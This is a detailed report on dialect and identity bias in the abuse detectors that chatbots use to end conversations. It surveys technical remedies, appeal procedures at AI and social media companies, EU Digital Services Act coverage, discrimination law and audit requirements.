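Equality alone is a poor target, though, because a company can reach it by treating the better-off group worse. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, group A has the higher false positive rate. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 raises B's rate to 26.9%, level with A's, without helping anyone in group A. A company can rule out this kind of solution by setting a maximum false positive rate for every group as well as a maximum difference between them.

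### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group without changing the classifier. The developer tries many thresholds on labeled test messages from each group and picks the one that gives that group the desired error rate. Raising the threshold for AAE, for example, reduces wrong flags for its speakers, but more abuse written in AAE goes undetected.

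Equalizing false positive rates can make a detector miss many real violations if the developer also requires equal precision. In the COMPAS data, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants while keeping precision equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova found many more workable combinations of error rates when precision could differ even slightly between groups.

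Setting a separate threshold for each group does not always help. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 online comments and searched for the best threshold for each group mentioned in the comments. The error rate on comments mentioning white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than on comments that mentioned no group, and the new threshold reduced that gap only to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. According to Surana, most harmless comments scored near zero, but a few scored as high as toxic ones, so no cutoff could separate those few from the toxic comments. The groups are the people a comment mentions, who may not include its author, and each group had fewer than 300 test comments.

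Separate thresholds should work better when a classifier scores everything from one group somewhat too high or too low. In early 2026, 19 teams took part in MultiPRIDE, a competition to recognize reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. One team, HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (*KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, 2026), set a separate threshold for each language and reported that F1 rose by 2 to 5 percentage points without retraining. A program can tell the language from the text, so users don't have to reveal anything about themselves. But the gain did not make up for a weak classifier, and the team's entries still scored below the organizers' baseline in Italian and English.

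The best threshold also depends on what the developer optimizes. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. Their Spanish system then recognized 87.5% of reclaimed uses, but only 37% of the posts it labeled as reclaimed were correctly labeled. Some of the others were neutral, so not all of these mistakes were missed abuse. Still, a developer concerned about wrongly ending conversations should choose the threshold by the false positive rate it can accept, because F1 combines both kinds of error in one score.

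### Calibration within groups

A classifier can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for comments that mention particular groups. Surana measured the average difference between a model's scores and the real frequency of toxic comments. It was 0.013 over all comments, but 0.087 for comments mentioning white people, 0.096 for gay and lesbian people and 0.144 for Jewish people. The overall figure was low because 91% of the test comments mentioned none of these groups.

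The usual repair is *temperature scaling*. The developer divides the classifier's raw outputs by one number before turning them into probabilities, which makes every score more or less extreme. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine guard models tended to be overconfident and that temperature scaling helped. It also recommends contextual calibration for developers who have no labeled messages for tuning. This method corrects a model's tendency to favor one answer regardless of the message. In Surana's test, temperature scaling changed nothing because the best number was 1. The scores were already right on average, and one number can't correct errors concentrated in a few groups.

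Multicalibration deals with that problem by requiring calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a procedure that finds the combination of group and score with the largest error and corrects the scores there. It then repeats the search, because correcting one group can disturb another. The procedure always ends after a finite number of rounds, and each round makes the scores more accurate by a standard measure.

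Suppose 100 messages mention a sexual orientation and score about 0.85, but only 40 of them break the rule. Calibration lowers their scores to about 0.40. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector stops flagging the 60 harmless messages but also misses the 40 abusive ones.

Older versions of multicalibration need a list of groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that needs only a set of features, such as age and country. It uses decision trees to find combinations of those features where the scores are wrong, and it stops when further corrections no longer help on held-out data. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. It improved calibration in 86% of cases across more than 120 of them, and in live tests on 27 models, it beat a simpler method on 24. This is unusually strong evidence that multicalibration works at scale, but the totals cover many kinds of prediction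 and do not show what happened to dialect gaps in abuse detection.

When a language model decides by itself to end a chat, there is usually no score to calibrate, but a developer could add one. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes separate predictors that take a prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer, and estimate the probability that the answer has some property, such as a safety violation. A similar predictor could estimate the probability that an ending is justified, and the developer could calibrate it for conversations about identity or in different dialects. Training it would require many endings that people had already judged.

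### Why calibration can't repair biased labels

All these corrections compare scores with labels, so they assume that the labels are right. Suppose 100 tweets in AAE score 0.7, and annotators labeled 70 of them abusive. The classifier is then calibrated on these tweets. If readers who know the dialect would call only 30 of them abusive, a calibration test will not detect the 40 wrong labels. Worse, if a classifier had learned to give these tweets the correct score of 0.3, multicalibration would raise the score to 0.7 to match the labels.

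Measures of error rates have the same weakness. Chouldechova warns that data on reoffending include only people the police catch, and cites FBI figures in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch one group more often than another, a fairness test that uses their records can give misleading results.

Better labels are the direct remedy. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call AAE tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect, so a developer could have people who know the dialect relabel the training data. This should reduce wrong flags, but annotators who become too lenient will also excuse real abuse. Giving the same information to a language model is riskier. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of paired tweets, one in AAE and one in standard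 English, on 12 traits. Naming the dialect worsened the bias in some cases. Showing both tweets together worsened it significantly, so a developer who uses a model for labeling should have it rate each text separately.

Careful recruitment of annotators does not guarantee consistent labels. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) used 165 native speakers, five for each post, and tried to balance the groups by gender and by whether annotators identified as LGBTQ+. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 in Italian but only 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English. The best F1 scores of the systems tested, averaged over reclaimed and other uses, followed the same order, at 0.90, 0.78 and 0.64.

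Automatic cleaning takes less work but could backfire. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find posts whose labels looked wrong and removed them before the final training. That makes sense if the errors are random. But if most annotators misread a dialect in the same way, the few correct labels will look wrong, and the cleaning may delete examples that could have corrected the final classifier.

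### Reweighting and balanced data

Retraining can give more influence to groups that are rare in the data. Surana tried two versions. *Reweighting* gives examples from smaller groups more weight. *Group DRO* keeps increasing the weight of whichever group the model currently handles worst.

Both methods made the model better at ranking. With ordinary training, a toxic comment that mentioned no group scored higher than a harmless comment about gay or lesbian people 80% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 92%. But toxic comments about white people became harder to tell from harmless comments that mentioned no group. The chance that the toxic comment scored higher fell from 95% to 83%.

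The table shows the share of harmless comments that scored above 0.9. These high scores are a more serious problem, which a developer who looked only at the rankings would miss.

| Group mentioned | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Muslims | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about these groups but raised a few of the scores close to 1. A cautious company would probably end chats only at very high scores, and both remedies would then have caused more wrongful endings. Each percentage is based on only a few comments, so its exact size is uncertain, but the increase appears for all three groups under both methods.

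When Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on equal amounts of each variety of English, the gap in false positive rates disappeared. They consider it infeasible to collect that much safety data for marginalized dialects, so they recommend drawing equally from each dialect during training, even if the same few examples are repeated. When at least 99.5% of the data was in standard English, the classifier failed on the other dialects in some training runs but not in others, so a developer who trains and tests only once could easily miss the problem. The result with balanced data may be optimistic, because a language model wrote the dialect versions and the classifier may have learned patterns in that model's writing.

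Fine-tuning on dialect has also helped with emotion detection, a related task. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that a model missed joy more often in AAE than in standard English, and that fine-tuning narrowed this gap without causing major errors on texts with little AAE.

### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues kept the general classifier and added a second one, trained on a large collection of AAE tweets. If the general classifier flags a tweet, a dialect program estimates whether it is in AAE. If so, the second classifier makes the final decision. It can cancel a flag but never add one, which suits a developer who mainly wants to prevent wrongful endings. The table compares the general classifier alone with the combination, known as an ensemble.

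| Training and test data | Harmless AAE tweets flagged, alone and with specialist | Toxic or hateful AAE tweets missed, alone and with specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | 30.8%, 26.2% | 0.2%, 0.4% |
| 2018 dataset | 22.9%, 18.3% | 0.1%, 1.6% |
| Four datasets, all toxic tweets | 30.0%, 27.7% | 0.8%, 1.6% |
| Three datasets, hate speech only | 3.5%, 0.8% | 52.4%, 79.5% |

These improvements look modest, and for the first two datasets the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Annotators had labeled so few AAE tweets harmless that the test sets contained only about 13 and 17 such tweets, so each improvement amounts to less than one tweet on average. The hate speech improvement is larger, but the ensemble missed four in five hateful tweets there.

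Some tweets counted as missed abuse were not abusive. The researchers examined all 17 of the ensemble's mistakes on AAE tweets in one run and attributed six to wrong labels. The specialist, though meant to protect Black writers, cleared two tweets attacking Black people after the dialect program had wrongly identified the tweets as AAE. An abuser who knew about the specialist could also imitate AAE to reach the more lenient classifier.

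The same study tested two methods that change how a single classifier learns. *MinDiff* penalizes the classifier when its scores for the two dialects follow different patterns. On the four combined datasets, it lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.23. The other method discourages the classifier from relying too heavily on particular words. One version cut wrong flags on AAE from 30.8% to 24.6% on the 2017 dataset but raised them slightly on the combined data, from 30.0% to 31.9%. Adversarial training, which has a similar goal to MinDiff, penalizes the classifier if a second program can work out the dialect from the classifier's internal calculations. However, a classifier trained this way still learns from the labels even if they are biased.

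### Matched pairs and changes inside the model

Another approach trains a model to judge a message the same way regardless of dialect. The developer writes each message in two versions with the same meaning, such as AAE and standard English, and penalizes the model for judging them differently. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes this method, called *counterfactual fairness fine-tuning*, as an effective way to reduce a language model's hidden prejudice against AAE. The paper measures bias in judgments about the writer's traits, so the effect on judgments of abuse still needs testing.

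The method works only if both versions deserve the same judgment. "Finna" and "about to" do, but the right judgment of a reclaimed slur depends on who says it, so a model trained to ignore the speaker would make mistakes.

Comparing sentences that differ only in the group they mention can also show where a remedy is needed. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. In matched sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and it could plausibly have been as low as 0.2. Eight of GLM's 13 wrong flags on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Making the model more lenient toward every mention of Black people would be too broad a remedy. It could also do harm, because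 differences between groups in missed hate speech remained in the matched sentences.

It may be possible to correct a model without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs. The goal was to make six open models continue AAE text in AAE instead of switching to standard English. Steering improved this about twice as much as the best alternative did, and the models' standard English stayed mostly fluent. But continuing a text is a different task from judging whether its writer is abusive, and only someone with access to a model's internals can use the method.

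### Disagreement and uncertainty

When annotators disagree, a developer normally trains on the majority label. A model can instead learn to predict the share of people who would object. If two of six annotators object, the training target is 0.33 instead of "acceptable". The developer then chooses how high the predicted share must be before the system acts. It might require nine in ten to end a chat, but only a third to give a gentle warning.

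Requiring near-unanimity protects people who use reclaimed slurs, but it lets through abuse that only its targets recognize. Consulting a more diverse group of people does not always lead to fewer flags, either. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, safety classifiers often missed biased images that a diverse group of raters considered harmful.

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. Surana had the ordinary model set aside the 30% of comments it was least confident about, and its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap between comments mentioning women and those mentioning no group fell from 3.6 points to 0.1, but the gap for comments mentioning white people fell only from 19.9 to 11.4, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes. With Group DRO, abstaining raised the error rate because the model's confidence no longer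 indicated whether it was right.

In a chat, the benefit of abstaining depends on what happens to the uncertain cases. If the system leaves those chats open, abstaining has the same effect as raising the threshold, including more missed abuse. It adds a further benefit only if a person or a better model then reviews the conversation. Like a strike rule, it does little for users whose ordinary writing the classifier confidently misreads.

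### Asking for or guessing the user's group

Reweighting, balanced data and matched pairs require information about groups only during development, when paid writers or volunteers can supply it. Separate thresholds and the AAE specialist require it for every message while the product runs. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on the speaker's identity, which the message often doesn't reveal.

MultiPRIDE tested whether an author's profile helps systems classify posts. In one part of the competition, teams saw only the post. In another, which covered Italian and Spanish, they could also use the author's Twitter biography. Of the 24 systems entered in both parts, including the organizers' baselines, 15 did worse with the biography, losing up to 0.15 in F1, and nine did better, gaining up to 0.03. The organizers, Ferrando and colleagues, had expected clear improvements. One team said generic biographies,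 such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", added noise.

Even a strong entry gained little from adding the biography to the post. In *GRUPPETTOZZO at MultiPRIDE*, Traina, Santoro and colleagues (2026) report that their Italian model's score rose from 0.883 to 0.898 and their Spanish model's from 0.729 to 0.730, while their multilingual model got worse in both languages. They suggest that a biography helps only when it fits the post closely.

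Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, went further and used a language model to predict whether each author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, based on the post, biography and writing style. The model labelled about 40% of authors in each language as members, and nobody checked these labels against what the authors said about themselves. The team then trained a second model to reproduce the labels and combined it with a slur detector. The combined system did slightly worse than their simpler model in both languages, though the differences could be due to chance. It also classified some plainly hostile tweets as reclaimed, including one expressing hope that the coronavirus would clear away gay and lesbian people. The team thinks the prediction about the author may sometimes have outweighed the words of the tweet.

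Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and they used the guesses only to train their model. A chatbot company that did this in a live product would infer its customers' sexual orientation from private conversations. A leak could expose people who had told nobody else and, in some countries, endanger them. Guesses based on writing style would also mainly protect people whose style the model associates with being gay. The potential harm is serious, and the competition offers little evidence of a benefit.

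Asking users directly which groups they belong to is more honest, but an abuser can lie, and a person who prefers not to answer would keep the higher risk of a wrongful ending. Many people would reasonably resent having to disclose their race or sexuality to get the same treatment as everyone else. If a user volunteers the information in a conversation, the model can take it into account there without the company storing it as a label. For dialect, a company can often avoid the question by training on balanced data and treating every user's messages the same way. It still needs some test conversations from people who have agreed to disclose their groups, to check whether the remedy worked.

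## Warnings, appeals and outside review

Even a well-trained detector will make some mistakes. A fair procedure can catch some of them, ideally before the user loses anything. The procedure should be more thorough when the penalty is more severe. Few people would wait a week for a ruling on a chat they can replace in seconds, but a suspended account justifies a careful review.

### One mistaken flag

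Suppose an airline's chatbot books the wrong date, and a customer who speaks African American English teases it: "Nah you wildin bruh, you had one job." A classifier flags the message as abuse.

The airline can still avoid real harm by sending a warning first. A useful warning quotes the message and names the rule, for example by saying that the system took the message as an insult to the assistant. "Please be respectful" doesn't tell the customer what to explain or dispute. Even a good warning wrongly accuses this customer, who could change only their dialect, so the system needs to accept an explanation as well as a change in behavior.

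The customer might reply that the flagged message was a joke. If the same classifier scores that reply, it may flag the reply too, because the customer is still writing in African American English (AAE). A different model or an employee should read the explanation together with the earlier messages. Some abusive users will also claim to be joking, but believing them once in a private chat usually leads only to a few more insults.

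If the system still classifies the message as abusive, it can ignore the insult and fix the booking, pause the chat for a few minutes, or pass the customer to an employee. Closing the chat should come after these options, and suspending the account after that. OpenAI's 2024 transparency report described responses ranging from disabling a link to a shared conversation to terminating an account, depending partly on the severity of the violation and the user's track record. However, a track record is unreliable if the earlier flags came from the same misreading of the user's dialect.

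If the chat closes, the customer should keep the transcript and be told which message broke which rule, in the system's judgment, and whether software or a person decided. The transcript saves the customer's work, and a reviewer needs all of it because the customer may have become angry only after a mistaken warning. *Who Should Set the Standards?*, a 2025 study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites research in which users who received an explanation were more likely to consider a removal fair. This helps only if the removal was right, since a confident explanation can also persuade people to accept a mistake. A specific explanation is more useful because it lets the customer point out what the system misunderstood.

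The reviewer should know the dialect used in the conversation. Choosing reviewers by race alone doesn't guarantee this, and it may not make them more lenient. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people from different groups judged the same online comments. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. A reviewer who favors more removals may still recognize a joke in African American English, so a company should test its reviewers on examples from the dialect.

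When the reviewer finds a mistake, the company should reopen the chat or account and delete the flag from the user's record. For example, a user in Romania contested a TikTok suspension for hate speech in March 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with social media companies, received the post in May, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok did both. If the strike had stayed, the user's next mistaken flag would have counted as a repeat offense.

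Restoration often comes too late to undo the practical harm. The airline customer may have missed the last cheap seat, and someone in a crisis needed help at the time. A refund or an extended deadline can repair some losses like the airline customer's.

The company should also correct the label on the message, look for similar flags and reverse the wrong ones, which helps people who never complained. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic can train its models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. One stated purpose is to improve the detection of harmful content. If the label stays wrong, that training could reinforce the mistake.

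### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic and OpenAI provide parts of this procedure, mostly for accounts. The table compares their published arrangements.

| | Chat ended by Claude | Account banned by Anthropic | Account deactivated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Required by the instructions reported in 2025 | For suspected violations, but not promised before every ban | For certain violations |
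| Way to object | Feedback on the ending | Appeal form | Appeal link or form |
| Access to past work | User can edit an earlier message and continue | Data export, sometimes restricted | Not promised on the help page |
| Detailed reason | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised on the help page |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None | None |

The arrangement for chats ended by Claude is reasonable where the user can simply continue on a new branch.

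Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* directs banned users to log in and fill out a form so its Safeguards team can investigate. Users who think they received a warning by mistake can email the company. According to the page, replies are taking longer than normal. Anthropic prohibits users from getting around a ban by opening another account.

A ban can also cost a user money. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms make payments generally non-refundable, except where the terms or the law provide otherwise. They also let the company suspend access without notice, and they cap its total liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100, to the extent the law allows.

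The appeal form requires the user to log in with the banned Claude account, so it doesn't help customers who are cut off by an assistant that a business has built on Claude. They have to complain to the business. Anthropic's warnings to these businesses depend on violations across the business's whole account. If a classifier wrongly flags African American English (AAE), a business with many AAE-speaking customers could reach a warning threshold sooner than others, even if each customer sent only one or two flagged messages.

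OpenAI lists "hate, harassment, and spam" among the reasons for deactivating an account. It asks people who appeal to include relevant context, so they can explain themselves only after losing access. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread rvarella started on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug deactivated accounts. A reply from the company's side confirmed that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and told affected users to open a support ticket. The thread shows that such mistakes happen, but it doesn't show how often.

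The two companies' published counts are of little help. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of the number appealed (Anthropic, 2025). Its figures for the first half of 2026 imply a reversal rate of about 11% (Anthropic, 2026). The higher rate could mean that more bans were wrong, that reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes, or that a different mix of people appealed.

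If the bans that nobody appealed in early 2026 were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because spammers and people who create accounts in bulk may not bother to appeal. Without a review of unappealed bans, the number of mistakes could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Anthropic also doesn't separate bans by reason or user group.

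OpenAI counts warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Treating that category as a count of people who lost access would therefore overstate the number.

Anthropic seems large enough to afford proper review of appeals. It received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 46 eight-hour shifts a day. Difficult cases would take longer, but many appeals from obvious spammers would take less time.

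### Appeals on social media

Social media companies publish more about appeals because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Software probably made many of the original decisions. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million explanations of moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that the vast majority of decisions were automated.

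Reversal rates vary widely between companies. Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46% for TikTok and 10% for YouTube. The reversal rate alone doesn't show whether YouTube makes fewer mistakes or its reviewers are less willing to overturn them.

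Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, usually for free, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. These bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the cases they decided, but many of those rulings may be weak evidence of who was right.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 disputes that the centre decided between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre could examine the content in 2,907 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those cases. In the other 7,378, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. If the defaults count as losses, the platforms lost 88% of all the disputes.

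Hate speech and harassment are the categories closest to conduct toward a chatbot. The centre overturned 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed and 17 of the 40 removals for harassment and bullying. Persistent users brought these cases, so the error rate across all removals is probably lower. The centre also disagreed with 70% of the decisions to leave up posts that people had reported as hate speech, so the platforms erred in both directions.

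The results for suspended accounts are the most relevant to chatbots. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. In some of the other cases, platforms said they could not find the content. An outside reviewer of a chatbot's decision would face the same obstacle if the company had deleted the transcript or refused to share it.

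Users who win don't always get their content or account back, because the rulings are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, another dispute body. The final outcome for the content matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for such bodies, but their criticism of missing evidence matches Appeals Centre Europe's experience.

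Case results from User Rights support letting users explain themselves early. It sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and the platform can change its decision before User Rights rules on the case. Platforms did so in 36% of completed cases. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another, so an explanation helps only if someone is prepared to consider it.

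### People who don't appeal

Companies have a legitimate reason to discourage frivolous appeals, but obstacles meant to do so can also stop people with good ones. A person interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) had heard from other creators that TikTok no longer gave users a box in which to explain an appeal. *AppealMod* (2023) instead asked banned Reddit users to answer a questionnaire. People who wrote toxic comments or insincere appeals were more likely to give up. Without demographic data, the researchers could not tell whether the questionnaire also discouraged marginalized users or people with limited English. They identified toxic appeals with Perspective, which is biased against African American English.

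Users who complain repeatedly also risk having their complaints ignored, because the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often file plainly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 92% of them at YouTube. If reviewers misread a dialect the same way the detector does, an honest user's complaints could look unfounded.

The best evidence on who complains comes from consumer fraud. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) separated being harmed from being willing to report it by using nine US legal cases in which the authorities had lists of both victims and complainants. Complaints relative to the number of victims fell by 61% as the Black share of an area's population rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share.

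The pattern appeared whether victims had lost tens of dollars or thousands. People who lose thousands have a strong reason to find out where to complain, so Raval doubted that lack of information was the cause and thought lower social trust more likely. If low trust also keeps people from appealing to AI companies, making the appeal button easier to find will help only a little. The study compared neighborhoods rather than individuals, and fraud is very different from a suspended account, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

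Differences in appeal rates could mislead a company. In a simplified, hypothetical case, a company suspends 500 accounts from each of two groups, and nobody who broke the rules appeals. Among wrongly suspended users, 20% appeal in group A and 7.8% in group B, a rate 61% lower.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals | 20 | About 16 |
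| Appeals as a share of suspensions | 4% | 3.2% |
| Wrongful suspensions as a share of suspensions | 20% | 40% |

The overall appeal rate is only 3.6%, although 30% of the suspensions are wrong. Group B also appeals less often, despite experiencing twice as many mistakes. A company that treated a low appeal rate as a sign of accuracy would conclude that its system worked well, and slightly better for group B.

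Raval suggests giving more weight to complaints from groups that rarely complain. In the fraud data, complaints from majority-Black areas needed about twice the weight of those from a typical area. An AI company has a better option because it has a record of everyone it suspended. It can review a random sample of suspensions, including those nobody appealed, to estimate the error rate directly.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers an ended chat

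The EU's Digital Services Act probably gives most users no right to appeal a privately ended chat. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must give reasons when they restrict a user because of that information, including the facts, the rule and any use of automation. Only hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, called online platforms, must offer a free complaint system, and they cannot leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Their users can then go to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe.

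A chatbot that saves conversations arguably hosts them, and locking a conversation could count as partly suspending the service, which would require the company to give a reason. The duty to handle complaints probably doesn't cover private chats. It more likely covers public features, such as public links to conversations or a catalog of custom chatbots. No court appears to have decided how these duties apply to an ended chat.

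The companies' own reports reflect the uncertainty. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its DSA report and states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints, but it does not specify whether these include ending or locking a chat. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. It describes action against accounts and Claude-based classifiers that detect violations.

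On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that OpenAI has four months to comply. The designation requires risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. It does not give users a right to appeal an ended chat, because the DSA's complaint-handling duties apply to online platforms, not to search engines as such.

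The new duties that come with ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not fully cover its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU and that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If that argument succeeds, the assessment could cover whether ChatGPT ends some groups' conversations more readily than others', because the risks listed in the DSA include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

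### Discrimination law

In Europe, disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits it in access to goods and services available to the public. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the company can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A separate directive covers sex. No comparable EU directive protects gay or lesbian customers, though many member states have their own laws.

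Britain's Equality Act 2010 is broader. It covers race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, disability and religion, among other characteristics, and expressly prohibits a service provider from discriminating by terminating a service. The provider can defend a neutral rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as protecting employees from abuse. An airline would find it harder to show that ending chats at the first flag was proportionate if a warning would have stopped nearly as much abuse.

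Neither law lists dialect as a protected characteristic. A claimant would have to show that the dialect is connected closely enough with race or ethnic origin for the rule to disadvantage a racial or ethnic group. Once there is enough evidence of discrimination, the company has to prove it did not discriminate unlawfully. But one person's transcript rarely shows a disadvantage to a whole group, and the company holds the other records.

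US federal law offers much less protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters. That part of the law does not mention sexual orientation, and courts have not settled whether it covers purely online services or disparate impact. Another statute, Section 1981, protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, but the claimant has to prove intentional discrimination. A classifier with unintended bias would usually not meet that test.

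Title VI of the 1964 act covers organizations that receive federal money, such as many universities and hospitals. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules on disparate impact. The order did not change the statutes, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims over hiring and other decisions at work.

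State laws differ on whether a discrimination claim requires proof of intent. California's main civil rights law for businesses generally requires it. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply disparate impact, which doesn't require such proof, to public accommodations as well as jobs and housing. There appears to be no published ruling that applies any of these laws to a chatbot that ended a conversation, so a claim would be a test case almost anywhere.

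### What an outside audit would need

An auditor would first run the matched-conversation experiment described earlier on the system customers use, and compare how often conversations in each dialect are ended. Major updates can change the result, so the auditor should repeat the test after each one.

The company should also give the auditor the number of conversations, warnings, endings, appeals and reversals for each group of real users. A reversal rate alone could be misleading. If reviewers reverse 40% of one group's appeals and 20% of another's, the system may make more mistakes with the first group, or that group may appeal only when the mistake is obvious.

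To measure wrongful endings directly, people who know the relevant dialects should review random samples of ended conversations, including those nobody appealed. About 385 endings per group are enough to estimate the share that were wrongful to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor should also sample conversations that stayed open, because otherwise a company could improve its results by letting abuse through.

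Companies usually don't know users' race or sexual orientation, and guessing them would create the privacy problems described earlier. Volunteers who state their own identity and agree to share their chats are a safer source of data, though they may differ from other users. The DSA's public data can't show differences between these groups, because the law requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language, but not for dialects or groups of users.

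The logs must show the whole conversation, the message that led to the flag, the score and threshold if there were any, and the versions of the model and its instructions. They should also record warnings, the user's explanation and the reviewer's decision. A company could let auditors examine the logs, with names removed, on its own computers instead of handing over copies. It would still need to keep the records long enough for an appeal and an audit, which increases the damage a leak could do.

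The law will soon require OpenAI to give outsiders some access to ChatGPT's data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly external audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to KPMG. From January 2027, approved researchers will also be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Their access to records of ended chats will depend partly on how the European Commission treats the chat function. Anthropic reported that its EU user numbers were well below 45 million in the six months to October 2025. As long as Claude stays outside the DSA's strictest tier, researchers will generally need Anthropic's consent to get its conversation logs.
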